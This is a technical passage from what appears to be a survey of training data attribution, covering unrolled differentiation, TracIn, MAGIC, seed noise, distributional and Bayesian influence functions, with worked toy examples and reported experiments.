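Write one step of gradient descent on the batch $B_k$ as

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \sum_{z' \in B_k} \nabla \ell(z', \theta_k),$$

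where the learning rate $\eta_k$ includes any division by the batch size. Suppose that the run uses $z$ once, at step $s$, and that we lower its weight there from 1 to $1 - \varepsilon$. The parameters after that step change by $\varepsilon\, \eta_s \nabla \ell(z, \theta_s)$, so their derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is

$$v_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(z, \theta_s).$$

The next batch contains the same examples as before, but the model computes their gradients at slightly different parameters. Differentiating the update gives

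$$v_{k+1} = v_k - \eta_k H_k v_k = (I - \eta_k H_k)\, v_k,$$

where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the summed loss on that batch. Repeating this until the end of training and applying the chain rule to the query gives

$$\mathrm{LOO}_\xi(z, q) \approx \nabla f(q, \theta_T)^\top (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\, \eta_s \nabla \ell(z, \theta_s).$$

The formula involves no inverse, so flat directions cause no difficulty. In a direction with curvature $c$, each later step multiplies the change by $1 - \eta c$. With a learning rate of 0.1, fifty steps shrink a change to about a hundred-thousandth of its size if the curvature is 2, and make it 11 times as large if the curvature is −0.5. Along a direction that stays flat, the change keeps its size.

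The derivation assumes neither convergence nor a unique minimiser, but it still extrapolates from a small reduction in an example's weight to complete deletion. For an interpolating model, this extrapolation can fail as badly as an influence function. A first-order method may therefore miss the effect of deletion, even though fixing the run defines that effect. In the two-weight model, the derivative for $b$ tends to zero as training continues, although deleting $b$ changes the prediction by −1.

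### Why gradient contributions do not simply add up

TracIn adds up gradient similarities between an example and the query, weighted by the learning rate, over the steps that use the example. Schioppa and colleagues show that the method assumes the rest of the run would have stayed the same.

The problem appears even in a two-step training run with one parameter $\theta$, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. The first step uses example $a$, with loss $\frac12(\theta - 4)^2$, and the second uses example $b$, with loss $\frac12(\theta - 2)^2$. The gradient of the first loss at 0 is −4, so $\theta$ moves to 2. The gradient of the second loss is zero there, so $\theta$ stays at 2.

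Without $a$, the parameter is still 0 when $b$ arrives, and $b$ moves it to 1. The true effect of deleting $a$ on the final parameter is therefore −1. Adding gradient contributions gives $0.5 \times (-4) = -2$, because this method counts the second step's movement as zero with or without $a$. Unrolling multiplies that −2 by the second step's factor, $1 - 0.5 \times 1$, which gives the correct −1.

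For a run in which $z$ appears $m_k$ times in batch $k$, the full derivative is

$$v_T = \sum_{k} \eta_k m_k \nabla \ell(z, \theta_k) - \sum_{k} \eta_k H_k v_k.$$

TracIn keeps only the first sum. The second sum contains the later batches' response to the change. In the example, that response is the +1 that $b$ would have supplied without $a$.

Wang and colleagues rewrite this response in terms of later training examples by approximating each batch's Hessian with products of the examples' gradients. An early document about quantum computing then has less influence if similar documents follow, because the model would have learned much the same thing from them. The approximation can miss such substitutes when the model already fits them. In the two-step example, the gradient of $b$ is zero when the model reaches it, so the approximation gives −2 again. They use the approximation for cross-entropy,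 not squared loss.

### Approximate and exact unrolling

Naive unrolling requires storing the parameters from every step, which takes far too much space for a large model. When Bae and colleagues proposed their approximation in 2024, the largest exact unrolling they knew of was on a network with 300,000 parameters.

Their method, Source, divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. They used six saved checkpoints to estimate these averages. For a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, a change made before the segment shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$ along a direction with curvature $\sigma$. For an example used within the segment, the method multiplies the gradient in that direction by

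$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

This factor is close to $1/\sigma$ when the curvature is high, as in an influence function. As the curvature approaches zero, the factor approaches $\eta K$ instead of growing without limit, because a short run cannot move the parameters far along a nearly flat direction.

The result is similar to damping of strength $1/(\eta K)$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the damping strength is 0.1. At a curvature of 0.01, Source multiplies the gradient by 9.5, and the damped inverse multiplies it by 9.1. With the PBRF, the user chooses the damping strength, whereas here the learning rate and number of steps determine it.

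In tests that included a GPT-2 model with 120 million parameters, Source predicted the effect of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods. Its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had trained in several stages. But Source estimates an average over possible batch selections, and Bae and colleagues compared it with averages over repeated trainings, so its accuracy is not evidence about any single run.

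Wang and colleagues do keep the order of the batches. They work backwards from the last step and store a vector for each training example, called the data value embedding, that summarises how the example's effect carries through to the end of training. The example's estimated influence on any query is the inner product of that vector and the query's gradient. For a small network trained on MNIST for three epochs, these estimates had a high rank correlation with the results of deleting an example and repeating the run, whether the deletion covered only the last epoch or all three. Estimates from influence functions had a very weak correlation with those results.

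They then applied the method to Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of a large text corpus. The estimated influence of training examples on the final model was high very briefly at the start of training, then stayed low for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. To test this pattern, they chose training batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. The resulting model was almost as good as one trained on carefully chosen batches throughout. This supports the general pattern but not the individual scores, which they checked against retraining only on MNIST. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

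MAGIC avoids these approximations and computes the derivative exactly. It starts from the query's gradient at the end of training, $u_T = \nabla f(q, \theta_T)$, and goes backwards. For gradient descent, the recursion is

$$u_k = (I - \eta_k H_k)\, u_{k+1},$$

and each use of an example $z$ at step $k$ adds $\eta_k\, u_{k+1}^\top \nabla \ell(z, \theta_k)$ to its score. One backward pass thus gives the scores of all training examples for one query. For Adam, the same procedure also differentiates through the optimiser's running averages. Instead of storing every intermediate state, the algorithm recomputes them from a small number of saved ones.

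Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random subsets of the training data and repeating the run with everything else fixed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The predictions also had the right magnitude. They became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because the effect is not linear in the weights.

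Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with ten seeds on CIFAR-10, retraining 300 models for each removal size. The correlation was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages, the correlation was above 0.99 at both removal sizes.

These are the best results so far for predicting what retraining a deep network would do, and they show that much of the earlier failure came from ignoring the training path. However, they are for random groups of examples rather than single examples, and even 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. Both language models started from a pretrained checkpoint, so their scores cover only the fine-tuning data.

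MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth in this sense. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first, and treating the result as the initial model, was enough to make a run smooth. But this leaves out the effects of data used in those early steps, which fall within the period when Wang and colleagues estimated that data had especially high influence.

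Computation is another obstacle, since each query takes three to five times as much as training the model. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward passes by combining several queries in each, but using 100 passes for 500 queries lost much of the accuracy. Their best method for predicting retraining then achieved correlations of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on the language model with 1% removed.

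Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that no first-order method can reduce its error by using more computation, and that random deletions are an easy test. If a dataset contains two copies of a document, deleting either may change little while deleting both changes a lot, so adding the two small effects would underestimate the combined effect. Gunn's alternative includes higher-order derivatives and can in theory reach any accuracy, provided that these derivatives shrink fast enough. So far, experiments have checked that condition only on a very small language model.

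### How far two runs can drift apart

A change to one example alters every later gradient, so two runs can separate even if they use the same batches. Schioppa and colleagues bound the distance between them. Let $d_k$ be the distance after $k$ steps. If the reweighting changes any gradient by at most $C\varepsilon$, and gradients at two points differ by at most $A$ times the distance between the points, then

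$$d_{k+1} \le (1 + \eta_k A)\, d_k + \eta_k C \varepsilon.$$

The existing gap can grow by a constant percentage at each step, like a debt with compound interest, while the reweighted example adds a little more. Over the whole run this gives

$$\lVert \theta_T(\varepsilon) - \theta_T(0) \rVert \le C \varepsilon S \left(1 + e^{2AS}\right), \qquad S = \sum_{k} \eta_k.$$

With $A = 1$ and $C\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.008 for $S = 1$ and 110 for $S = 5$. The bound is a worst case, and on a strongly convex loss, small steps would bring the runs back together.

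In deep networks the growth was close to this worst case. Schioppa and colleagues increased the weight of 16 training examples and continued training BERT and a ResNet image classifier, keeping the batch order and dropout masks fixed. The distance grew exponentially with $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Wang and colleagues prove a more optimistic result, in which the error of unrolling stays bounded however many steps the run has. The two results are compatible because this one assumes a learning rate of $C/\sqrt{Tk}$ at step $k$, for some constant $C$, which keeps $S$ below $2C$ for any number of steps. It also assumes that curvature falls during training. If a real schedule lets $S$ grow, the bound no longer applies.

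Schioppa and colleagues next tested whether influence scores remain useful as training runs diverge. They slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time and continued training with the same batches. They then compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with influence scores calculated at the starting checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high, and it also declined. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence methods can predict the effect of such a change for only a limited number of training steps.

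That conclusion does not extend to methods that follow the whole run. This experiment computed its scores from the starting checkpoint, without information about later steps. MAGIC uses those steps, and its predictions remained accurate to the end of training when the recipe was smooth. The fading is still a serious problem for anyone who has only one checkpoint or whose training run is not smooth enough to differentiate.

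### A single changed row in pretraining

Speck and Shepard measured the effect of one training example on pretraining directly, by rerunning the training. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. The versions were identical except at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak. In three versions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in that step's batch with a fixed text containing a 194-token passage, and they left the fourth version unchanged.

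One passage truthfully described Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. Another described an invented session pianist, and the third was random characters. The true and invented passages changed the batch gradient by almost exactly the same amount. For each seed, all four models had bit-for-bit identical weights just before the change.

To isolate what the models had learned from a passage, Speck and Shepard compared the model that saw it with the one that saw the other fluent passage in the same surrounding text. Fifty steps later, the model that had seen the invented passage predicted it better by 0.039 nats per token, or a 4% higher probability. For the true passage, the advantage was 0.044 nats. Both effects were positive in all eight seeds.

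By the end of training, neither effect was detectable. The estimates were 0.0095 nats for the invented passage ($p = 0.25$) and −0.0093 nats for the true one ($p = 0.71$). With eight seeds, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting effects of 0.025 and 0.079 nats, respectively. If the effects had persisted at their original sizes, it would probably have detected the one for the invented passage but not the one for the true passage, so the evidence that the model lost what it had learned is good for the invented passage and weak for the true one.

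The final effect could be nonzero even for the invented passage. An advantage of 0.025 nats per token over 194 tokens would make the whole passage about 125 times as probable, which could matter to someone checking whether a model reproduces a particular text.

By contrast, the distance between the weights of a changed run and those of its twin was tiny at step 249, when the model could still predict the passage better. It then grew to 44.1% of the distance between two runs with different seeds, and most of that growth happened by the middle of training.

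| Measure at the end of training | Changed run and its twin | Two different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235.0 | 532.9 | 44.1% |
| Interpolation loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

Speck and Shepard conclude that the change moved the model within its basin but not out of it. The random characters moved the weights almost exactly as far as the fluent passages did, so the distance mostly reflects how training amplifies any disturbance rather than what the model learned from the text.

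The two percentages are hard to compare because networks trained from different seeds arrange equivalent units differently, which increases the distance between them. Speck and Shepard therefore treat 44.1% as a lower bound. These differences in arrangement also raise the loss barrier between seeds. If aligning the units reduced this barrier as much as it did for Li and Shen with Pythia-6.9B, the barrier of 0.148 would no longer look small by comparison.

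The planned comparison between the true and invented passages found a difference in barrier of 0.007, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 0.032 or more. It also found no detectable difference in loss on held-out text, where the detection limit was 0.0013 nats. The tests of how well models predicted the passages were exploratory additions. The experiment used only one pair of fluent passages, one model size and one insertion point, and the true passage's subject also appeared elsewhere in the training data. An example inserted later, or repeated many times, might leave a lasting effect.

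### Does the answer belong to the example or to the seed?

Bae and colleagues object that the effect of deleting an example from a single run may be "noisy and idiosyncratic", so they average over runs. The near-zero correlations between initialisations in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment support this objection. A large effect in one run may therefore be due more to the seed than to the example.

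Ilyas and Engstrom reply that people often want to explain one particular model. A company deploys a single set of weights from one training run, and an artist who asks whether a painting contributed to that model's output is asking about that model, not others the company might have trained. Variation between seeds limits how well any method can predict a new run from the data alone, but once the random choices are fixed, only the data can change the result. Gunn also prefers this definition and considers it more demanding.

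The reply is right about the model that exists, but there is no training record for the counterfactual model. If the painting had been missing from the start, the company's program would have shuffled a slightly shorter list and probably produced different batches. Leaving a gap in the original batches is a reasonable convention for isolating the painting's effect, but it does not show what would have happened. The choice matters if training is as sensitive to tiny changes as Jordan found.

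A control like Speck and Shepard's helps separate the effect of the example's content from this sensitivity. If replacing the painting with an unrelated image changes the output as much as deleting it does, the change from deleting it is poor evidence that the model used the painting. This test requires the original code, data order and random choices, which outsiders rarely have. A buyer deciding whether to license the painting for a future model instead needs to know its average effect over the runs that might produce that model.

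## Comparing distributions of training runs

One can define influence over all the runs that a training procedure might produce, instead of fixing the random choices of a single run. A dataset then determines a probability distribution over trained models, and an example's influence is the change in this distribution when training omits the example. This definition does not require a unique minimiser, but it does require a distribution for the random choices, and estimating a small effect can take a very large number of runs.

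### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

Let $X = f(q, \theta(D; \xi))$ be the measurement on a query after training on the full dataset, and $Y = f(q, \theta(D \setminus z; \xi))$ the measurement after training without $z$. Both are random because $\xi$ is. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional influence as any measure of the difference between the two distributions. With the reduced dataset first, their three main examples are

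$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[X]}_{\text{mean influence}}, \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)}_{\text{variance influence}}, \qquad \underbrace{W_2(X, Y)}_{\text{Wasserstein influence}}.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Given equal numbers of runs of each kind, one can estimate it by sorting both lists of outputs, pairing them by rank, and computing the root mean square of the differences within pairs.

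The two-weight model illustrates all three. Example $a$ has input $(1,0)$ and target 1, example $b$ has input $(1,1)$, and the prediction for the query $(0,1)$ is $w_2$. Suppose the starting weights follow a standard normal distribution. If the target of $b$ is 1, every run on both examples ends at $(1,0)$ and predicts 0 for the query. Without $b$, the second weight keeps its starting value, so the predictions have mean 0 and variance 1.

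| Target of $b$ | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 1.41 |

In the first row, deleting $b$ leaves the average prediction alone but makes individual predictions unreliable.

A wider spread of predictions can raise the mean loss even when the mean prediction stays the same. If the correct answer for the query is 0, the average squared error in the first row rises from 0 to 1, because average squared error equals the variance of the predictions plus the squared error of their average.

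Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they fitted networks to points on a one-dimensional curve. Removing one training point moved the average prediction most, but a different point had the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing that point changed the mean only modestly but sharply widened the spread. They also used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal would greatly change the variance of a measurement but barely change its mean, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes. Engineers could use such scores to find data that make a model's behaviour depend on the seed.

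*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) reports that deleting training images with high attribution scores shifted the distribution of retrained diffusion models more than deleting the same amount of randomly chosen data.

### Averaging influence over models

Averaging over runs predates this general definition. Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed it in 2021, after finding that leave-one-out effects hardly correlated between initialisations. They argued that an example's influence depends on the state of the model that trains on it, so one should estimate its expected value over the states that training might reach.

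To test this, they averaged influence scores over 20 models with different initial weights and data orders, did the same with 20 other models, and correlated the two averages. The table compares this correlation with the correlation between single models.

| Method | MNIST, single | MNIST, average of 20 | CoMNIST, single | CoMNIST, average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
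| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| TracIn (checkpoints) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Averaging made TracIn's estimates more consistent, but on CoMNIST it barely improved the consistency of leave-one-out retraining. Even on MNIST, the rank correlation between the leave-one-out averages was only 0.13, so a few large effects probably account for most of the agreement between them.

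A stable average can still be inaccurate. Karthikeyan and Søgaard planted a trigger pattern in some training images, mislabelled them, and checked whether averaged scores could identify them as the cause of errors on test images with the same trigger. Every method succeeded on MNIST, but representer points failed on CoMNIST, even though their averaged scores had a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of models.

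### How many runs a small effect requires

Suppose that a measurement varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that deleting an example changes its mean by $\delta$. With $n$ independent runs on each dataset, the standard error of the estimated change is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, $\delta$ has to be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

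$$n \approx 2 \times 2.8^2 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 16 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Detecting an effect as large as the seed noise takes 16 runs on each dataset. Detecting one a tenth as large takes about 1,600, and one a hundredth as large about 160,000.

In Jordan's 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, one test image was classified correctly 36.2% of the time. If deleting a training example raised that share to 37.2%, detecting the change would take about 36,000 runs with the example and 36,000 without it, more in total than Jordan trained.

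Reusing seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. The mean influence equals the run-specific effect averaged over seeds, so one can train with and without the example under the same random choices and average the differences. If the paired outputs have correlation $\rho$, the required number of runs is multiplied by $1 - \rho$. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce 1,600 runs to 160. But where training amplifies tiny changes, $\rho$ may be close to zero. Karthikeyan and Søgaard used the same initial weights for both models in a pair. With 20 pairs, one can reliably detect a mean effect only if it is at least 0.63 times the standard deviation of the run-specific effects, which may explain their result on CoMNIST.

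Another way to save computation is to use each run to test every example at once. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. At their speed of 40,000 models a day on eight GPUs, this takes about a week. Each of the 50,000 training images is in about half of the random subsets, so about 150,000 models were trained with it and 150,000 without it. By the formula above, this is about enough to detect an effect of a hundredth of a standard deviation, where the standard deviation now also includes variation from the rest of the dataset. Testing every image separately with the same precision would take almost eight billion runs.

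For each query, Ilyas and colleagues then fitted a linear function that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its training set:

$$g(S') = c_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} c_i.$$

The output was the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients $c_i$ favoured solutions with mostly zero coefficients. On new random halves of the data, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 models trained on each half. No function of the dataset could predict individual runs as well, because models trained on the same half still differ.

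Ilyas and colleagues define the effect of removing a set of examples as an expected difference, so they estimate a mean influence. They tested removals of between 10 and 1,280 examples from the full dataset, but not single deletions. The predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images.

A coefficient in such a model averages an example's effect over random halves of the data, so it is not a leave-one-out effect. Suppose a query's output is 1 if training includes at least one of two identical images and 0 otherwise. Deleting one copy from the full dataset has no effect. In a random half, however, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each copy gets a coefficient of about 0.5. The sum of the coefficients correctly predicts the effect of deleting both copies, but each coefficient overstates the effect of deleting one copy.

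### Noise in measured effects

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) argues that, as well as estimating the average effect, one should check whether it is distinguishable from the noise. The paper treats the trained model as a sample from a posterior distribution, the probability distribution over parameters given the data. For each dataset, Nguyen, Seo and Oh took 50 samples, using the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs.

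The experiments measured every pair of training and test images, so they used very small datasets. One had 150 training and 900 test images from three MNIST classes, and the other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. For each pair, a statistical test checked whether the average leave-one-out effect differed from zero. The table gives the average p-values for a two-layer convolutional network.

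| Dataset | Initial weights vary | Batch order varies |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three classes | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Varying the initial weights caused more noise than varying the batch order. Larger models had noisier effects. When only the batch order varied, the average p-value on MNIST was 0.786 for a fine-tuned vision transformer and 0.025 for the small convolutional network.

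The exact p-values are hard to interpret. If no example had any effect, a correct test would give an average of 0.5, so a higher average suggests that the test is poorly calibrated. The test compares each of the 50 models from one dataset with each of the 50 from the other and treats the 2,500 differences as independent, which makes p-values too low. It also does not account for the starting weights shared by runs with and without an example, which can make p-values too high. The large contrast between initial weights and batch order on MNIST is better evidence than any single p-value.

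In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test images with stable effects, but these pairs were rare. They recommend using and testing attribution methods only on such pairs. New runs are needed to confirm the selected pairs, because even a correct test at the 5% level would select about 12,500 of 250,000 pairs by chance if no effects existed.

They also found that no attribution method they tested had average scores that correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret such failures differently, writing that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models only slightly, so the change is hard to detect from a single retrained model, and even a perfect prediction of the new distribution would correlate poorly with individual runs.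 They show that common attribution methods can approximate the distribution of models retrained without one example.

Noise plausibly explains many of the near-zero correlations. Nguyen and colleagues used only ten separate runs on each dataset, so their averages may also have been too noisy to show a correlation. But approximating the distribution after deletion is an easy test if deletion barely changes it, since a method that always predicted no change would also do well. Influence functions also make systematic errors that averaging does not remove.

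### Influence functions as a limit of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a new justification. They prove that, under certain conditions, the parameter response that unrolled differentiation calculates converges to the set of vectors

$$H^{+} \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*) + r_0, \qquad H r_0 = 0.$$

The first term is the pseudoinverse influence function at the local minimum $\theta^*$ that the run approaches. The second term is a vector along the flat directions. This vector depends on the history of the run and may never converge.

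The two terms arise because later training steps shrink a change along curved directions but preserve it along flat ones. If a direction has positive curvature $c$ and the example's gradient along it is $g$, the response settles at $g/c$, as in an influence function. In a flat direction, the response is the sum of all the changes added during training.

The theorem requires neither convexity nor a unique minimiser, but it has other conditions:

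- Gradients and curvatures must stay bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and the response must also stay bounded.
- The learning rate must shrink slowly enough for training to travel any distance, but fast enough to average out the noise from batches. A rate proportional to $1/k$ at step $k$ qualifies.
- The run must approach a local minimum and not a saddle point.
- At the minimum, the example's gradient must have no component along flat directions. Otherwise the response grows without limit.
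- The non-zero curvatures at the minima must not come arbitrarily close to zero, and gradient descent must converge quickly enough once it is near a minimum.

On a regression task predicting concrete strength, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached about 0.9 late in training. The gradients of the measurements had only a tiny component along flat directions, so leaving out $r_0$ made little difference. This result is encouraging but may not hold for much larger networks.

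The theorem gives much weaker support for influence functions when the model interpolates the training data exactly. The example's gradient is then zero at the minimum, so the condition about flat directions holds automatically and the term $H^{+}\nabla\ell$ is zero. Any remaining response lies along the flat directions, which influence functions leave out.

In a linear model, the flat part is also zero, so adding the influence function to each trained model predicts that deletion leaves the distribution unchanged. But in the two-weight model with target 2 for $b$, deleting $b$ has a Wasserstein influence of 1.41. The theorem is still correct because it concerns the first small reduction in $b$'s weight in the loss, and the distribution changes only when that weight reaches zero.

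In a nonlinear network, the flat part can matter. In Vardi and Shamir's single ReLU unit, an example changes the final model even though the unit has stopped responding to it by the end of training. The third weight is then a flat direction and the example's gradient is zero, so an influence function assigns the example no effect. The theorem does not strictly cover this case because ReLU is not smooth, but the same mechanism produces $r_0$.

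A second theorem replaces training with a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a parameter setting falls exponentially as its loss rises. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the global minimisers. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently small reduction in an example's weight, moving each minimiser by its influence function approximates the new distribution at least as well as any other small, smooth shift. They assume that the example has the same loss at every global minimiser. Interpolating models satisfy this assumption because the example's loss is zero at each minimiser, but the influence function is then also zero.

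### Bayesian influence as a covariance

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses a distribution over parameters near one trained model $\theta^*$:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \beta_i\, \ell(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\Big).$$

The weights $\beta_i$ are all 1 at first, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull towards $\theta^*$. Lowering the weight of $z$ makes parameters that fit $z$ badly more probable. If those parameters also fit the query badly, the average loss on the query rises. Differentiating the average gives

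$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_z} \mathbb{E}[f(q, \theta)] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z, \theta),\, f(q, \theta)\big).$$

This is why sampling parameters can replace inverting the Hessian.

If the loss is roughly quadratic near $\theta^*$, the samples are approximately normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma = (H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The leading terms are then

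$$\nabla \ell^{\top} \Sigma\, \nabla f + \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{tr}\big(H_f\, \Sigma\, H_z\, \Sigma\big),$$

where $H_f$ and $H_z$ are the Hessians of the measurement and of the loss on $z$. The first term is the damped influence function. The second includes an effect that influence functions miss, because it need not vanish when the example's gradient is zero.

In the two-weight model with target 2 for $b$, half the squared error as the loss, and $\gamma = 0.01$, the loss on $b$ has zero covariance with the query prediction at the exact fit. Its covariance with the query loss is 0.48, because giving $b$ less weight in the training loss makes the model's second weight more variable. The positive sign is correct, but removing $b$ completely would raise the average query loss by 49. Only the pull would then restrain the second weight, and its variance would grow from about 2 to 100. The covariance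 therefore underestimates the increase by 99%, and the increase itself depends on $\gamma$.

The experiments tested how well each method predicted losses on CIFAR-10 after a network with two million parameters was retrained on random subsets of the data. Bayesian influence performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the inverse-Hessian formula, and better than gradient similarity and TRAK. It was slightly better than EK-FAC on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. When the experiment was repeated with five seeds, the methods agreed with one another within each seed, but their scores varied substantially between seeds. The paper suggests that either the score is unreliable or influence functions do not capture the true effect of individual examples.

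Results were weaker for fine-tuning Pythia-14M. Even after a wide search for good sampling settings, Bayesian influence had a correlation of 0.11 with retraining, compared with 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for gradient similarity. The standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.13, so these differences are uncertain. On the largest Pythia model tested, which has 2.8 billion parameters, Bayesian influence was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC for a small set of queries, but the paper did not compare the Bayesian influence scores for that model with retraining.

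The covariance may be more useful for describing an existing model than for predicting a retrained one. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, 2026) used it to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They measured how strongly the loss on a new input varied with the losses on trusted examples as the parameters changed, and treated a weak relationship as a sign of abnormal processing. Across seven attacks on image classifiers, the method had an average detection rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This use of the covariance doesn't depend on how the model would have turned out under different training, so it avoids the problem of choosing a retrained model.

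### Runs that change basins

Sampling near one trained model cannot show that retraining would end in a different basin. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the samples stayed very close to the trained parameters. According to the paper's formula, the experiment's settings correspond to a damping constant of 50 on the average training loss.

Sampling around several trained models, or shifting each by its influence function, would cover more basins but still miss any change in how often training reaches each basin. Such a change can matter a lot, as a model with one parameter shows. The total loss is again $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, with minima at −1 and 1, and the example to be deleted contributes $-\theta/2$. The starting points are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With small steps, half the runs end at each minimum, so the average final $\theta$ is 0.

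Without the example, the minima move to −1.06 and 0.93, and the boundary between their basins moves from 0 to 0.127. Runs that start between 0 and 0.127, which make up 6.4% of all runs, now end at the left minimum instead of the right one, and the average endpoint falls to −0.19. The influence function predicts a shift of −0.0625 for both minima and for the average, about a third of the average's true change.

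The formula still gives a third of the average effect when the example's weight is reduced by a smaller amount, because the share of runs that switch basins and the shift of the minima both shrink in proportion to the change in weight. For almost every starting point, the formula gives the correct derivative for the individual run. But averaging these derivatives does not give the derivative of the average, because a few runs switch basins. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' first theorem concerns the derivatives of individual runs, so it does not guarantee that shifting each trained model gives the right distribution.

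### Which distribution, and which model?

The influence of $b$ also depends on the distribution chosen for the starting weights, and the data do not determine that choice. In the two-weight model, the mean of the starting weights determines the mean influence of $b$, just as a single starting point determined its leave-one-out effect. Doubling their standard deviation quadruples the variance influence.

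In practice, the training code often defines a distribution over training runs, since it specifies how to initialise the weights and shuffle the data. Engineers may also change the architecture or learning rate, and the code doesn't determine whether the distribution should include such changes. Averaging influence over seeds alone gives little information about how much those changes would matter.

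Nguyen and colleagues mention that one can keep an existing model fixed and treat only the retrained model as random. This mixes the effect of removing the example with the effect of the original model's random seed. Suppose a released model misclassifies a query that 60% of training runs get right. Retraining without an irrelevant example would then correct the error 60% of the time, but so would retraining on the full dataset. Isolating the example's effect requires subtracting the second rate from the first, which again means taking the difference between two distributions.

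An average may also not match any model that training would produce. In the one-parameter example, the average parameter on the full data is 0, but no run ends there, and the loss is higher there than at either minimum. The same can happen with predictions. Ilyas and colleagues searched for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the average margin on a test image negative. For about half of the test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough. But a negative average does not mean that every retrained model would misclassify the image. The average is easier to justify if a company deploys an ensemble, which combines the outputs of many runs.

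Comparing whole distributions captures more than comparing their averages, but it can still miss a change that affects every individual model. Suppose that half of all seeds give "cat" for a query and half give "dog", and that deleting an example reverses the answer under every seed. The distributions with and without the example are identical, so the mean, variance and Wasserstein influences are all zero. Detecting the change requires comparing the two models trained from each seed, one with the example and one without it.

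## Consequences for testing attribution and for claims of deletion

Influence scores may correlate poorly with retraining because the scores are bad estimates, because noise from the seed dominates the retraining results, or because the scores and the retraining measure different quantities. A better solver improves a bad estimate and more training runs reduce the noise, but neither helps in the third case.

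The same difficulties arise when a company says it has removed someone's data from a model. That claim is a comparison between the model and one that never trained on the data, and there may be many such models.

### Exact answers to different questions

Li and colleagues turn their three-part specification of influence into a formula. Let $B$ be the behaviour measured on the query, and let $\theta'$ be the counterfactual model that results from an intervention on the example $z$ and a training process. The estimand, the exact quantity that a method should approximate, is

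$$I(z, q) = \mathbb{E}\big[B(q, \theta') - B(q, \theta^*)\big],$$

where the expectation covers any randomness in the process. If two methods share a specification and disagree, at least one of them is inaccurate. If their specifications differ, both can be exact and still disagree.

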